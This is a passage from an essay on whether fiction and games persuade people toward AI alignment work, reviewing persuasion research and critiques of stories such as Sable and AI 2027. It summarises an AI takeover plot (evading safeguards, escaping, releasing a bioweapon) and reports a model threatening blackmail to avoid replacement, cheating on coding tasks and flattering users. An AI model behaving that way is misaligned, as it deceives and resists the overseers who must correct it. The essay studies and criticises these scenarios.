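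|---|---|---|---|
| Works on alignment after ten years | 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 |
| Works on alignment after ten years | 0.5% | 2.5% | 580 |
| Takes an introductory course within two years | 10% | 15% | 680 |

Samin reached 1,500 winners in about two years. A study of that size could miss even a doubling of the number of researchers, but it could detect a fivefold increase, or a moderate rise in the number of people who take a course. Three groups of 680 would need just over 2,000 winners. After five and ten years, the organiser could check careers using doctoral theses, papers and staff pages, which would cover people who ignore questionnaires. Whoever checks shouldn't know which group each person was in.

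Olympiad results are public, so a quicker study could compare Samin's recipients, who already have the book, with students who narrowly missed a prize. But in Russia, winning the national olympiad also gets a student into university without entrance exams, which might change a career more than the book would. Winners from a few years before December 2022 would be a better comparison, although they chose their careers when far fewer people were talking about AI.

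## What stories and play convey that argument does not

An experiment with Samin's spare copies could measure whether HPMOR changes careers, but it wouldn't explain how. Psychologists who study persuasion have a partial explanation in narrative transportation, the state of being absorbed in a story. For about 25 years they have tested whether it changes people's beliefs.

### Lost in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined transportation as a melding of attention, mental imagery and feeling. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room and may also lose sight of facts that contradict the story. People assessing an argument instead compare it with what they already know and look for objections.

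To measure absorption, Green and Brock wrote 15 statements for readers to rate on a seven-point scale, which gives totals from 15 to 105. One is about whether readers could picture themselves in the scene, another about whether their minds wandered, and a third about whether the events had changed their lives. In most of the experiments, students read a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. When Green and Brock replaced the murder with a clown blowing bubbles, the average score fell from 74 to 62.

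In the first experiment, with 97 students, the half who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common than the other half did. In the second, 69 students read the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages each, and the others more than ten. A third experiment, with 274 students, again linked absorption to beliefs that fitted the story. It made little difference whether Green and Brock presented the murder as fiction, a newspaper report or a doctor's dream.

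These results could mean only that trusting people are easily absorbed and also easily persuaded. The fourth experiment was a better test, because Green and Brock changed how absorbed the readers were. About 165 students read a story in which a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an iceberg, refuse to eat each other. Some read it as they would for pleasure, while others had to look for words that a child of nine or ten wouldn't know. The word-hunters were less absorbed, and they agreed less with statements about loyalty, such as that people should lay down their lives for their best friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement was 4.65, against 4.86 for the ordinary readers and 4.50 for students who hadn't read the story. Divided by the typical spread of the scores, the gap between the two groups of readers is

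(4.86 − 4.65) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.34 standard deviations

Looking for hard words may also have made the story harder to follow. When Green and Brock adjusted for readers' scores on a true-or-false comprehension test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. It was still significant when they instead adjusted for comprehension as judged from the thoughts readers had written down.

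In Green and Brock's study, people who enjoy hard thinking were absorbed about as easily as anyone else and circled no more passages as false, so HPMOR's clever readers weren't necessarily protected from its influence. But Yudkowsky kept asking them to stop and look for clues. A reader trying to solve the Final Exam was checking the story against everything they knew, which Green and Brock say absorbed readers don't do. Results from a nine-page story about a murder may therefore be a poor guide to how five years of guessing affected HPMOR's readers.

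### How large the effects are

In a meta-analysis summarised by OnFiction (2014), a blog on the psychology of fiction, Tom van Laer and colleagues found that people were more absorbed in a story if they knew the genre, paid attention and had more education. HPMOR's readers, many of them students who had grown up with Harry Potter, fit this description well. Realism seems to matter too. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at a fraternity reunion, and those who found the story more realistic tended to be more absorbed in it. Branwen's links to real papers might make his story more absorbing for readers who recognise them.

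Absorption is only useful to a persuader if it changes what people think. A meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard (2016) found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that fitted it and 0.19 with attitudes, equivalent to between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies, with 978 people in all.

The newest large analysis covers 77 experiments with 24,380 people. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, included films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, but no printed stories. Their main results, in standard deviations, were:

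| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Story against no story or an unrelated one | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| The same, in laboratories only | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| The same, in field experiments only | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |
| Story against a factual message with the same content | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

An effect of 0.24 means that the average person who got the story ranks above about 59% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. In field experiments, where people are freer to ignore a programme, the figure is about 54%, and the true effect could be zero.

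The last row matters most for the comparison with argument, but it is the least certain. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 experiments that compared a story with a factual message. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined a different set of 14, nearly all about health, and found that stories had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations on attitudes and intentions but none on beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, another meta-analysis, also links stories with intentions but describes statistics as better suited to both beliefs and attitudes. On this evidence, a story is a doubtful way to convince people that misaligned AI is likely, but a somewhat better way to make them want to do something about it.

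Stories may be less persuasive in print than in audio or video. In *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies, audio and video stories had a significant effect but print stories did not. In Oschatz and Marker's figures, however, print had the larger advantage, although the difference could be due to chance.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to read or watch them. In several of their experiments, people enjoyed a story more than a factual message with similar content, but none of the experiments let people choose between the two or do something else. Jeff Kaufman's experience fits this suggestion, since he gave up on Yudkowsky's essays but later enjoyed HPMOR. However, Wimmer and colleagues (2026) concluded that people may be more willing to consider a text that challenges their beliefs if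 it is presented as an explanation rather than a story. People who chose the explanation mostly wanted comprehensive information. Someone who already suspects that AI is dangerous and wants to know why may want the same.

### Whether the effect grows

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether beliefs taken from fiction get stronger after reading. Readers at first discount a claim because they know it came from a story. If they later remember the claim but forget its source, they stop discounting it. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect.

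At the University of Cologne, 58 people read a 19-page story about a kidnapping in which characters made eight true statements and eight false ones, including that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 read an unrelated story for comparison. On a nine-point scale, the false statements lowered readers' agreement with the truth by 0.34 points immediately after reading and by 0.61 points two weeks later. Appel and Richter tested different people at the two times, only 29 in each group, so they didn't observe any one reader's false beliefs growing stronger over the two weeks.

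Other researchers have struggled to reproduce sleeper effects, which Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". Rahmani and colleagues report that when researchers measured both early and late effects in one study, the late effects were nearly always smaller. Oschatz and Marker found that a story's advantage over a factual message was about the same after an average of two months as at the start, which would also happen if the effects of both faded by the same amount. They found that absorption helped to explain the immediate advantage but not the later one.

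HPMOR reached its readers repeatedly, through new chapters and ongoing discussion among fans. A short story's effect depends more on what the reader remembers.

### Playing compared with reading

Experiments have found that games about hardship can increase or reduce players' concern for the people portrayed. Wei Peng and colleagues (2010) tested *Darfur is Dying*, a browser game in which players fetch water for a refugee camp while militias hunt them. Players became more willing to help people in Darfur than participants who read the same information or watched somebody else play. Gina Roussos and John Dovidio (2016) tested *Spent*, in which players try to get through a month on very little money. The game didn't improve attitudes towards poor people overall, and it made some players less sympathetic. Roussos and Dovidio suggest that making choices in the game leads players to think people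 can choose their way out of poverty.

In *Bad News*, as in *Universal Paperclips*, the player is the villain, in this case a publisher who gains followers by spreading disinformation. Melisa Basol and colleagues (2020) found that people who had played it rated misleading posts as less reliable than people who had played *Tetris* did. In experiments by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021), the effect lasted three months if the researchers kept testing the players, but otherwise faded within about two. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham later reanalysed several such studies and concluded that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, including true news. A game about a treacherous AI might likewise make players distrust AI in general without helping them tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

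### What an argument could do instead

These averages hide the fact that stories and games can convey several things, some of which an essay conveys just as well.

Fiction is clearly better than argument at showing the view from inside an alien mind. A reader can understand Bostrom's sentence about paperclips and still picture the AI as a resentful servant, whereas a player of *Universal Paperclips* has to act on the machine's goal. But fiction usually makes characters more familiar. Green and Brock found that absorbed readers liked the characters more, and Rahmani and colleagues found hints that stories are especially good at reducing prejudice against outsiders. Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) had 75 people meet a humanlike robot, and those who had first read a science fiction story about it found it less eerie than those who had read a factual leaflet or nothing. A story narrated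 by a machine could therefore encourage readers to attribute human motives to machines.

An argument can convey much about exponential growth. People tend to extend a curve as if it were a straight line, as Americans did with coronavirus cases in March 2020. Joris Lammers and colleagues found that a few sentences of simple instructions for avoiding this error improved people's estimates and increased their support for social distancing. A clicker game may still make the lesson more vivid.

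Unlike an essay, a game can make people complicit, because they have to act. In *Universal Paperclips*, the player presses the button that releases the HypnoDrones. This carries a risk, because the results for *Spent* suggest that players draw conclusions from having been in control. Someone who destroys the world in a game may decide that a more decent person in charge would have stopped, and miss the point that the goal was at fault.

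Fiction seems to have less of an advantage in conveying urgency. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those describing AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. Headlines are neither arguments nor stories, so raising concern may not require a story. Urgency also means ranking a problem above others, and Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies of whether stories change people's priorities. The estimated effect was 0.16 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46.

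Yudkowsky mainly wanted HPMOR to give readers an example of how to think. A textbook can do this with worked examples, but few people read textbooks for fun. In Uganda, Daniel Semakula and colleagues tested a podcast that used short stories to teach parents how to judge claims about medical treatments. Afterwards, 71% of the listeners passed a test, compared with 38% of parents who had heard ordinary health announcements. A year later, most of the gap had closed. The podcast also explained each lesson directly, so the result supports using stories that include explanations, as HPMOR's early chapters do.

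A reader can accept that alignment matters and still assume that the work is for somebody else. A novel might change that by giving the reader a sense of the person they could become, though a biography or a conversation with a young researcher could do this equally well. The economist Emma Riley tested this with *Queen of Katwe*, a film about a girl from a Kampala slum who becomes a chess champion. Ugandan pupils who saw it shortly before their national exams were less likely to fail mathematics than pupils who saw a fantasy film. But the heroine was a real person from their own country, and the exam was already on their timetable, while Harry's readers had to find an equivalent to the exam for themselves.

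### Knowledge or the feeling of it

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people who feel they have learned something from fiction are right. Plato wanted to keep most poets out of his ideal city, partly because he thought they imitated things they didn't understand.

The best case for fiction starts from the fact that not all knowledge consists of statements. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Martha Nussbaum argues that novels teach in a comparable way, by training readers to notice what matters in a particular situation, which no list of principles can do. Other philosophers treat stories as long thought experiments. Readers of *Crystal Nights*, for example, can work out for themselves whether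 Cliff's excuses hold up, and the fact that he is fictional hardly affects the answer.

Sceptics answer that the lessons are either trivial or unsupported. Jerome Stolnitz pointed out that the supposed truth in *Pride and Prejudice*, once stated, is something everyone already knew, such as that pride and prejudice can keep attractive people apart. Gregory Currie adds that novelists, unlike scientists, face no regular check on whether they have got people right, and that readers rarely test what they think they have learned. This is a bigger problem for stories about AI than for most fiction, because no novelist has experienced being a superintelligence in the way a war novelist may have experienced war.

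Some psychological research supports the sceptics. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found in *Learning From False Stories* that people largely ignored a number they knew to be false, but that a story they knew to be false still influenced their beliefs. People were also more confident in the beliefs they formed after the false stories. The stories led them to imagine the events, and the effect vanished when the researchers made the stories more neutral. A vivid story can evidently make people feel that they know something when they have no evidence for it.

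The sceptics are probably right that fiction can't support forecasts. Branwen's story may feel real, but it isn't evidence of how likely a takeover is. The sceptics are less convincing when they doubt that stories and games can show what is possible or teach people about themselves. *Universal Paperclips* shows one way a harmless goal could reward seizing power, and players who kept going after releasing the HypnoDrones learned how easily a rising number holds their attention.

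### From an opinion to a career

Rahmani and colleagues found few examples of stories that changed people's broad values. Stories usually changed attitudes only on the particular issue they covered, and few people choose a career because they hold one opinion slightly more firmly.

A small change in the average can still matter at the extremes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enthusiasm for alignment follows a bell curve and that only people more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, about 6 in 1,000, try to enter the field. If a story raised everybody's enthusiasm by 0.24 standard deviations, about 12 in 1,000 would try. With the smaller effect from field experiments, about 8 would. This calculation assumes that the change lasts for years and that the most enthusiastic people move as much as everybody else, and it leaves out mathematical ability, money and the supply of jobs.

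A field experiment in Tanzania looked more directly at careers. Kjetil Bjorvatn and colleagues studied more than 2,000 secondary school students and paid some of them to watch a television series about young entrepreneurs, which ran for almost three months. The researchers found some evidence that the viewers became more interested in business, but little sign that more of them had started businesses. The viewers' school results also got worse, and fewer of them continued their education. A questionnaire given after the last episode would have shown the interest in business but not the effects on schooling.

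## Errors that stories and games introduce

Stories can also give people the wrong idea of what AI will be like. Yudkowsky complained about this in October 2007, more than two years before he started HPMOR. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

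Most of these people treated the films more like history than prophecy, as though the war between humans and machines had already happened on another planet. Yudkowsky admitted doing something similar. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character didn't exist.

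He thought that films do much of their damage before anybody weighs any evidence, because they determine which possibility people discuss. He measured this in bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim. Suppose that a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* starts at odds of 1 to 2^100. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are

2^98 ÷ 2^100 = 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%

Five more bits of evidence bring the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. Nearly all the evidence is needed to make the scenario worth discussing, and someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules has skipped that evidence.

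Yudkowsky nevertheless went on to recruit with fiction. He could fairly say that HPMOR isn't a forecast, since he kept AI out of it. That defence doesn't apply to *That Alien Message*, which he published seven months after the warning and which draws a conclusion about real machines. It also doesn't apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his September 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, because one of its three parts is a story about an AI called Sable.

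### Eight steps at 80% each

A novelist can't write "I don't know" about the details of a scene. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A real novelist has to pick one, which makes the scene easier to picture but less likely to come true, because the hero could have been holding something else.

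People often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, though added detail can never make it more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave a higher figure on average, although relations break off in every case where both events happen. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

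The forecasters had some excuse. If nobody in the first group had thought of Poland, the second group learned something useful from the question. A story can also alert readers to a danger they had missed, but they still shouldn't think the whole plot is more likely than its ending.

Suppose that a plot about an AI takeover needs eight independent things to happen, each with an 80% chance. Most readers would accept any one of them without complaint, but the chance of all eight is

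0.8^8 ≈ 0.17, or 17%

Real events are rarely independent. A company careless enough to miss one warning will probably miss the next, so the true probability could be higher. Still, a story can be unlikely even if every step in it is likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website, they write that the Sable story "isn't a prediction" and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any one path very unlikely. Their reply is that many paths can lead to the same place. Suppose that whenever one of the eight steps fails, the machine can try an alternative that also has an 80% chance. Each stage then fails only 4% of the time:

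0.96^8 ≈ 0.72, or 72%

The story's ending has a 72% chance, but the path it takes to get there has a 17% chance. A scenario can therefore illustrate a likely kind of outcome even when its specific events are unlikely.

But one story can't show that the other paths exist. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, and say they had no time or space to write them. Counting stories could also mislead people. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, used an analogy to explain why in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). If an aeroplane has ten windows that can each be open or shut, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible arrangements leave at least one open, but aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because the builders want them shut. Similarly, the number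 of imaginable paths to ruin matters less than how well people can steer away from them.

Optimists also have to multiply probabilities. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% sure that everything necessary will go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that he hadn't been arguing against a 10% chance, and that the book claims far more than that, which it does. The calculation is a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of either ruin or survival.

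### Sable and AI 2027

A group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, which Scott Alexander helped write. In an interview quoted in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AIs take over the work of AI research and its staff find signs that one of them is working against them. In one ending, the United States keeps racing China and everybody dies. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humanity survives.

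*AI 2027* reached a large audience, and Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought parts of it read like a thriller (*The “AI 2027” Scenario*). An Inference Magazine article, also titled *AI 2027*, recommended it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction.

Sable belongs to a company called Galvanic, which has trained it with a new method that makes it cleverer the more processors it uses at once. Galvanic sets it to work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours on 200,000 processors. Sable thinks in long lists of numbers instead of words, at 100 lists a second on each processor:

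100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 trillion

If each list were worth only one English word, a person would need over 14,000 years to think them all. In the hours Sable spends thinking them, it develops a way of thinking that Galvanic's safeguards don't recognise. It shapes its next round of training to preserve its new aims, escapes and steals cryptocurrency. Lonely people who believe it is their boyfriend help it. It then releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but gives people cancer a month later. Governments give it enormous computing power to look for cures, and people die once it no longer needs them.

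In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he had joined the *AI 2027* team because their story didn't sound like bad science fiction, but he thought the Sable story did. He objected mainly to Galvanic's new method. As far as he knew, nothing like it existed, and it justified exactly the point on which Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more moderate people, that a single AI will suddenly turn dangerous. He argued that they should defend the method at length if they think it's likely, and that otherwise he couldn't see why they had included it except "to rig the game in their favor".

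He also found the plot too exciting, since each twist gives readers another chance to decide the whole story sounds crazy. In *AI 2027*, people gradually hand the economy to an AI because it makes economic sense.

Alexander was comparing the book with *AI 2027*, a rival he had worked on, and this second objection is partly a matter of taste. A quiet plot isn't necessarily more probable. *AI 2027* has dates, invented companies and presidential meetings, so it is also very unlikely to come true in detail, and its calm tone may make that harder to notice. It came with forecasting models, but *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* doubts that most readers looked at them closely, in which case readers were persuaded mostly by the story.

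His objection to the training method is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they wanted an especially slow scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

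AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later retold the story without the new method. According to the channel's list of changes, its Sable is closer to present language models, in that it reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The plot still works, which suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't need the method, although the channel could choose how its version ended.

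### One machine against everybody

Branwen's Clippy, CelestAI, Sable and the player of *Universal Paperclips* are each a single machine with no serious rival. In 2025 and 2026, however, several American and Chinese companies had AI systems of similar ability and ran many copies of each.

In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that one AI is easier to write about, because a story with many would need to explain their politics. But they think having only one is realistic, since a small difference in ability can have a huge effect. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons fall to 133 after 100 generations. If each produces 1.02, the 1,000 become about 7,200. They also point out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each briefly alone in their class, though other companies soon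 caught up with ChatGPT.

The assumption matters because other AIs might help people defend themselves. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) complained that the scenario gives superpowers to only one side. Even its pessimistic ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, but people are still helpless when the AI attacks them with a biological weapon. He argued that if technology advances that quickly, defences should too.

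The other AIs may not be on humanity's side. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other. The book mentions thousands of machines waiting for the right day to act together, though it doesn't tell that story. Readers who know only stories about a single machine may never ask whether people could rely on some AIs to restrain others, which is one of the most important practical questions about safety.

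### A mind that wakes up overnight

During one night's training, HQU works out that it might be Clippy, and Sable turns against its makers within 16 hours. Garfinkel doubts that a single system will make such a jump. If AI improves gradually, he expects people to see smaller failures first, in systems that can't destroy the world.

People saw such failures in 2025. In a test by its maker, Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read invented emails revealing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and it often threatened to expose him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT overly flattering. These incidents support the stories' depiction of machines that deceive people or resist replacement, but they count against a sudden awakening, because the developers noticed the problems while the systems were still fairly weak.

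In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, argued that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in AI capability. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to fail because it gets only one try, she wrote, but gradual progress would give it several. Max Harms, who works at MIRI and has written a novel in which several AIs become powerful together, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's story, improves itself very little until people have already lost control. He compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers may have years of experience with spacecraft but still get only one real attempt.

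Collier withdrew some of her wording in reply, but maintained that the plot makes no sense unless Sable is radically different from earlier systems. She seems right about the plot. Harms has the better argument about the danger, because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and he thinks the "steady trickle of red flags" so far hasn't been enough to change what the companies do. The book's website suggests an alternative opening with no breakthrough, in which AIs slowly spread through the economy and everything is mostly fine until an ordinary Tuesday when they become able to push people aside.

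### Motives borrowed from people

In films, robots tend to want revenge or freedom. Bostrom's paperclip example was supposed to stop readers from expecting AI to have human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares try to do the same with a story about Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to keep people talking. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people so that they will chat forever. In later versions, it prefers artificial partners, meaningless strings of text or angry conversations.

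Real systems have turned out less strange than Mink. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their book's online list of real misbehaviour as evidence of "alien drives". The list includes the blackmail, the cheating and the flattery, as well as antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate jobs with AI, reply that everything on the list is distinctly human. Collier made a similar point about flattery, which keeps customers coming back.

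This is a good objection to the list, and a reader who has learned only that AIs will be nothing like people may be surprised by systems that learned to write from human text. But a model that behaves like a person doesn't necessarily have human motives. Developers train models to imitate people, so a model would sound human whatever its goals were, and it may have learned the blackmailer's role from stories. Instrumental convergence would also lead one to expect blackmail from a machine that somebody is about to replace. Even human motives wouldn't make a very powerful machine safe, since plenty of people would be dangerous with that much power.

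### A wish taken literally

In *Friendship is Optimal*, Hanna gives CelestAI a goal in one sentence, and CelestAI carries it out exactly. The same mistake ruins King Midas, who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold. TIME reported in a profile of Paul Christiano that alignment researchers no longer worry about this mistake. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a system's answers and the system learns to produce answers they are likely to rate highly, so nobody has to write down the goal.

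Newer stories have mostly corrected the error. In one, the company Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which ends up with aims Galvanic never intended. *Universal Paperclips* still depends on a fixed goal, which suits a game built around increasing a number.

But TIME's summary was too reassuring. A system that learns to get high ratings can learn to flatter its raters, as ChatGPT did in 2025, and one rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them. These are milder forms of Midas's problem, in which the machine satisfies the measure but misses its purpose. *Friendship is Optimal* gives readers the wrong picture of how the goal gets into the machine but a useful one of what can go wrong afterwards.

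Yudkowsky now warns that AIs will have strange values because companies grow them instead of designing them. Collier points out that he reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AIs. She takes this as a sign that evidence has too little effect on his beliefs. It could also mean that his argument never depended on how people build AIs, but then present training methods can't count as evidence for it.

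### Heroes and guaranteed answers

Stories favour lone heroes, like Harry escaping the graveyard on his own, because readers can follow one mind more easily than a committee. Heroic responsibility gives the hero a reason to act alone. Alignment research mostly doesn't work this way. Christiano's method grew out of other people's earlier work, and he told TIME that the most important change the field could make was to bring in a lot more people. Barnett and colleagues credit the improvement in chatbots from GPT-1 to GPT-5 to a long series of repairs rather than any single solution.

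The best defence of the lone hero is that in 2010 so few people worked on alignment that one person could change the field. Collier thinks most of its present members are there because of Yudkowsky in some way. But he drew them in through writing and persuasion, which didn't solve the technical problem.

Readers of the Final Exam also knew that Yudkowsky wouldn't have set it without an answer. In alignment, though, a safe method may not exist, or people may not find it in time. Someone who came to the field expecting a puzzle could spend years looking for a single elegant trick when the useful work is many partial measures, or a law that gives researchers more time.

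Yudkowsky threatened his readers with a sad ending, which Hollywood is less willing to do. His 2007 essay quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Stories that warn of disaster have the opposite bias, because the plot requires the humans to lose. In *Universal Paperclips*, the supervisors never become suspicious and switch the machine off, since that would end the game after an hour. Yudkowsky and Soares invite sceptics to write a detailed story in which everything goes well, and predict that it will rely on an AI that is unrealistically weak or easy to align.

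They propose an international treaty to halt AI development, but Alexander thought they skipped the hard part of that too, which is getting the major powers to agree. He didn't doubt that those powers could enforce a ban once they had agreed on one. He compared the pages on enforcement to socialists discussing which jobs they will have after the revolution.

### Stories that nothing could refute

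Barnett and colleagues argue more broadly that events can't prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI's misbehavior as evidence for their theory and explain its good behavior by saying it learned to seem friendly in training. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings biscuits to the office of planning to poison everyone. They call the result "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact". They also complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with a parable or is itself a story.

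The critics' company would lose a great deal if governments followed the book's advice, but that doesn't make them wrong, and their charge is partly fair. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the Sable story against the eight-step calculation by saying that every detail in it may be wrong, but that also means no event can refute it. The story only illustrates their argument and can't test it.

*AI 2027* is easier to check. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Alexander's hope that people would find it concrete enough to call it totally wrong and write their own version. Lunt did so, putting his own forecasts on record. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* says the claim that AI would be making OpenBrain's research 50% faster by early 2026 is plausible but too soon. Someone with access to a real company's records could check such a figure. Kokotajlo's deadline for AIs that beat humans at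 everything is still more than a year away. If it passes without them, he will have been wrong about the date, but his readers could still believe that the rest of the story will happen later.

Part of the difficulty comes from the subject, because nobody would survive to confirm a prediction that a superintelligence would kill everybody. The only fair tests are of what should happen beforehand, and what they show depends on whose view is being tested. A machine lying to avoid replacement is evidence against the view that AIs would remain passive tools, but not against the view that AIs would scheme and companies would fix it.

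Barnett and colleagues' own theory, that AIs have human drives, has a similar problem. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and murder, so almost anything an AI does would fit the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares offered a possible exception, the bizarre behaviour that strange inputs can produce in language models. Barnett and colleagues dismissed it because somebody had designed the inputs to cause trouble. They also wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. That argument relies on what people had caught by November 2025, and every serious incident weakens it.

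Transformer's *Book Review* makes the more useful criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares make too little of the growing evidence that what they worry about has begun to happen. They would have answered Barnett and colleagues better by clearly listing what they expect AIs to do in the next two years, and what would change their minds, than by telling another parable.

### Whether fiction's recruits think differently

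If stories introduce errors, researchers who came to alignment through fiction might still hold some of them. They might be more likely than their colleagues to expect a single AI or a sudden takeover, or to look for one clever solution. Apparently nobody has tested this. Alexander's MIT students are evidence only of how people enter the field.

The LessWrong census could provide a first comparison, since it has also included questions about global catastrophes. A difference would be hard to interpret, because people who came through HPMOR probably read more of Yudkowsky's essays too and could have got their views from those. A better survey would record what alignment researchers had read, when they entered the field and how likely they think each kind of failure is, and compare people who started in the same year.

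The individual cases don't suggest that the stories permanently settle readers' opinions. Alex Turner came to alignment research through HPMOR and later criticised the common assumption that training makes a system want its reward. Alexander, who has read Yudkowsky for many years, puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and guesses that MIRI puts it at 95 to 99%.

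## From accidental to commissioned fiction

By 2021, some effective altruists were offering to pay for stories like HPMOR instead of waiting for another to appear by accident. That September, in *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest*, Gertler (2021) listed four works that he thought had helped the movement grow, including HPMOR and Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", about a kingdom used to feeding its people to a dragon that represents ageing. Gertler, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), wrote that the fable seemed to have strongly influenced a famous entrepreneur who later gave tens of millions of dollars to related causes.

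Gertler thought rationalist fiction took too long to reach its ideas. He asked for stories that readers could finish in one sitting and that might make them look into effective altruism. Yudkowsky had sent readers to the Sequences to learn what Harry knew, and Gertler hoped for stories that deserved a similar note about CEA's online courses. His suggestions included a story about AI risk "catchy enough to finally knock out paperclips".

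CEA offered $10,000 in prizes, and a donor, Owen Cotton-Barratt, added $12,000. The five judges were Gertler, the journalist Kelsey Piper and three fiction writers, including Alexander Wales, the HPMOR critic who wrote *The Metropolitan Man*.

Gertler at first wanted every entry posted on the forum, where people could discuss it. A science fiction writer with the username WSCFriedman pointed out that this would put professionals off. Magazines treat anything a search engine can find as already published, and the few that buy reprints usually pay about a seventh of the normal price. A writer who entered and lost would have given up the chance to sell the story. Gertler added a private entry form, and the eventual winner used it.

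In December, Gertler (2021) announced in *Creative Writing Contest* that the winner was "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing", by a writer called atb. The story is a fantasy about a witch who tries to trap Death in a spell like a spider's web, so it did not replace paperclips as a route into AI alignment.

### Seven rules for 2045

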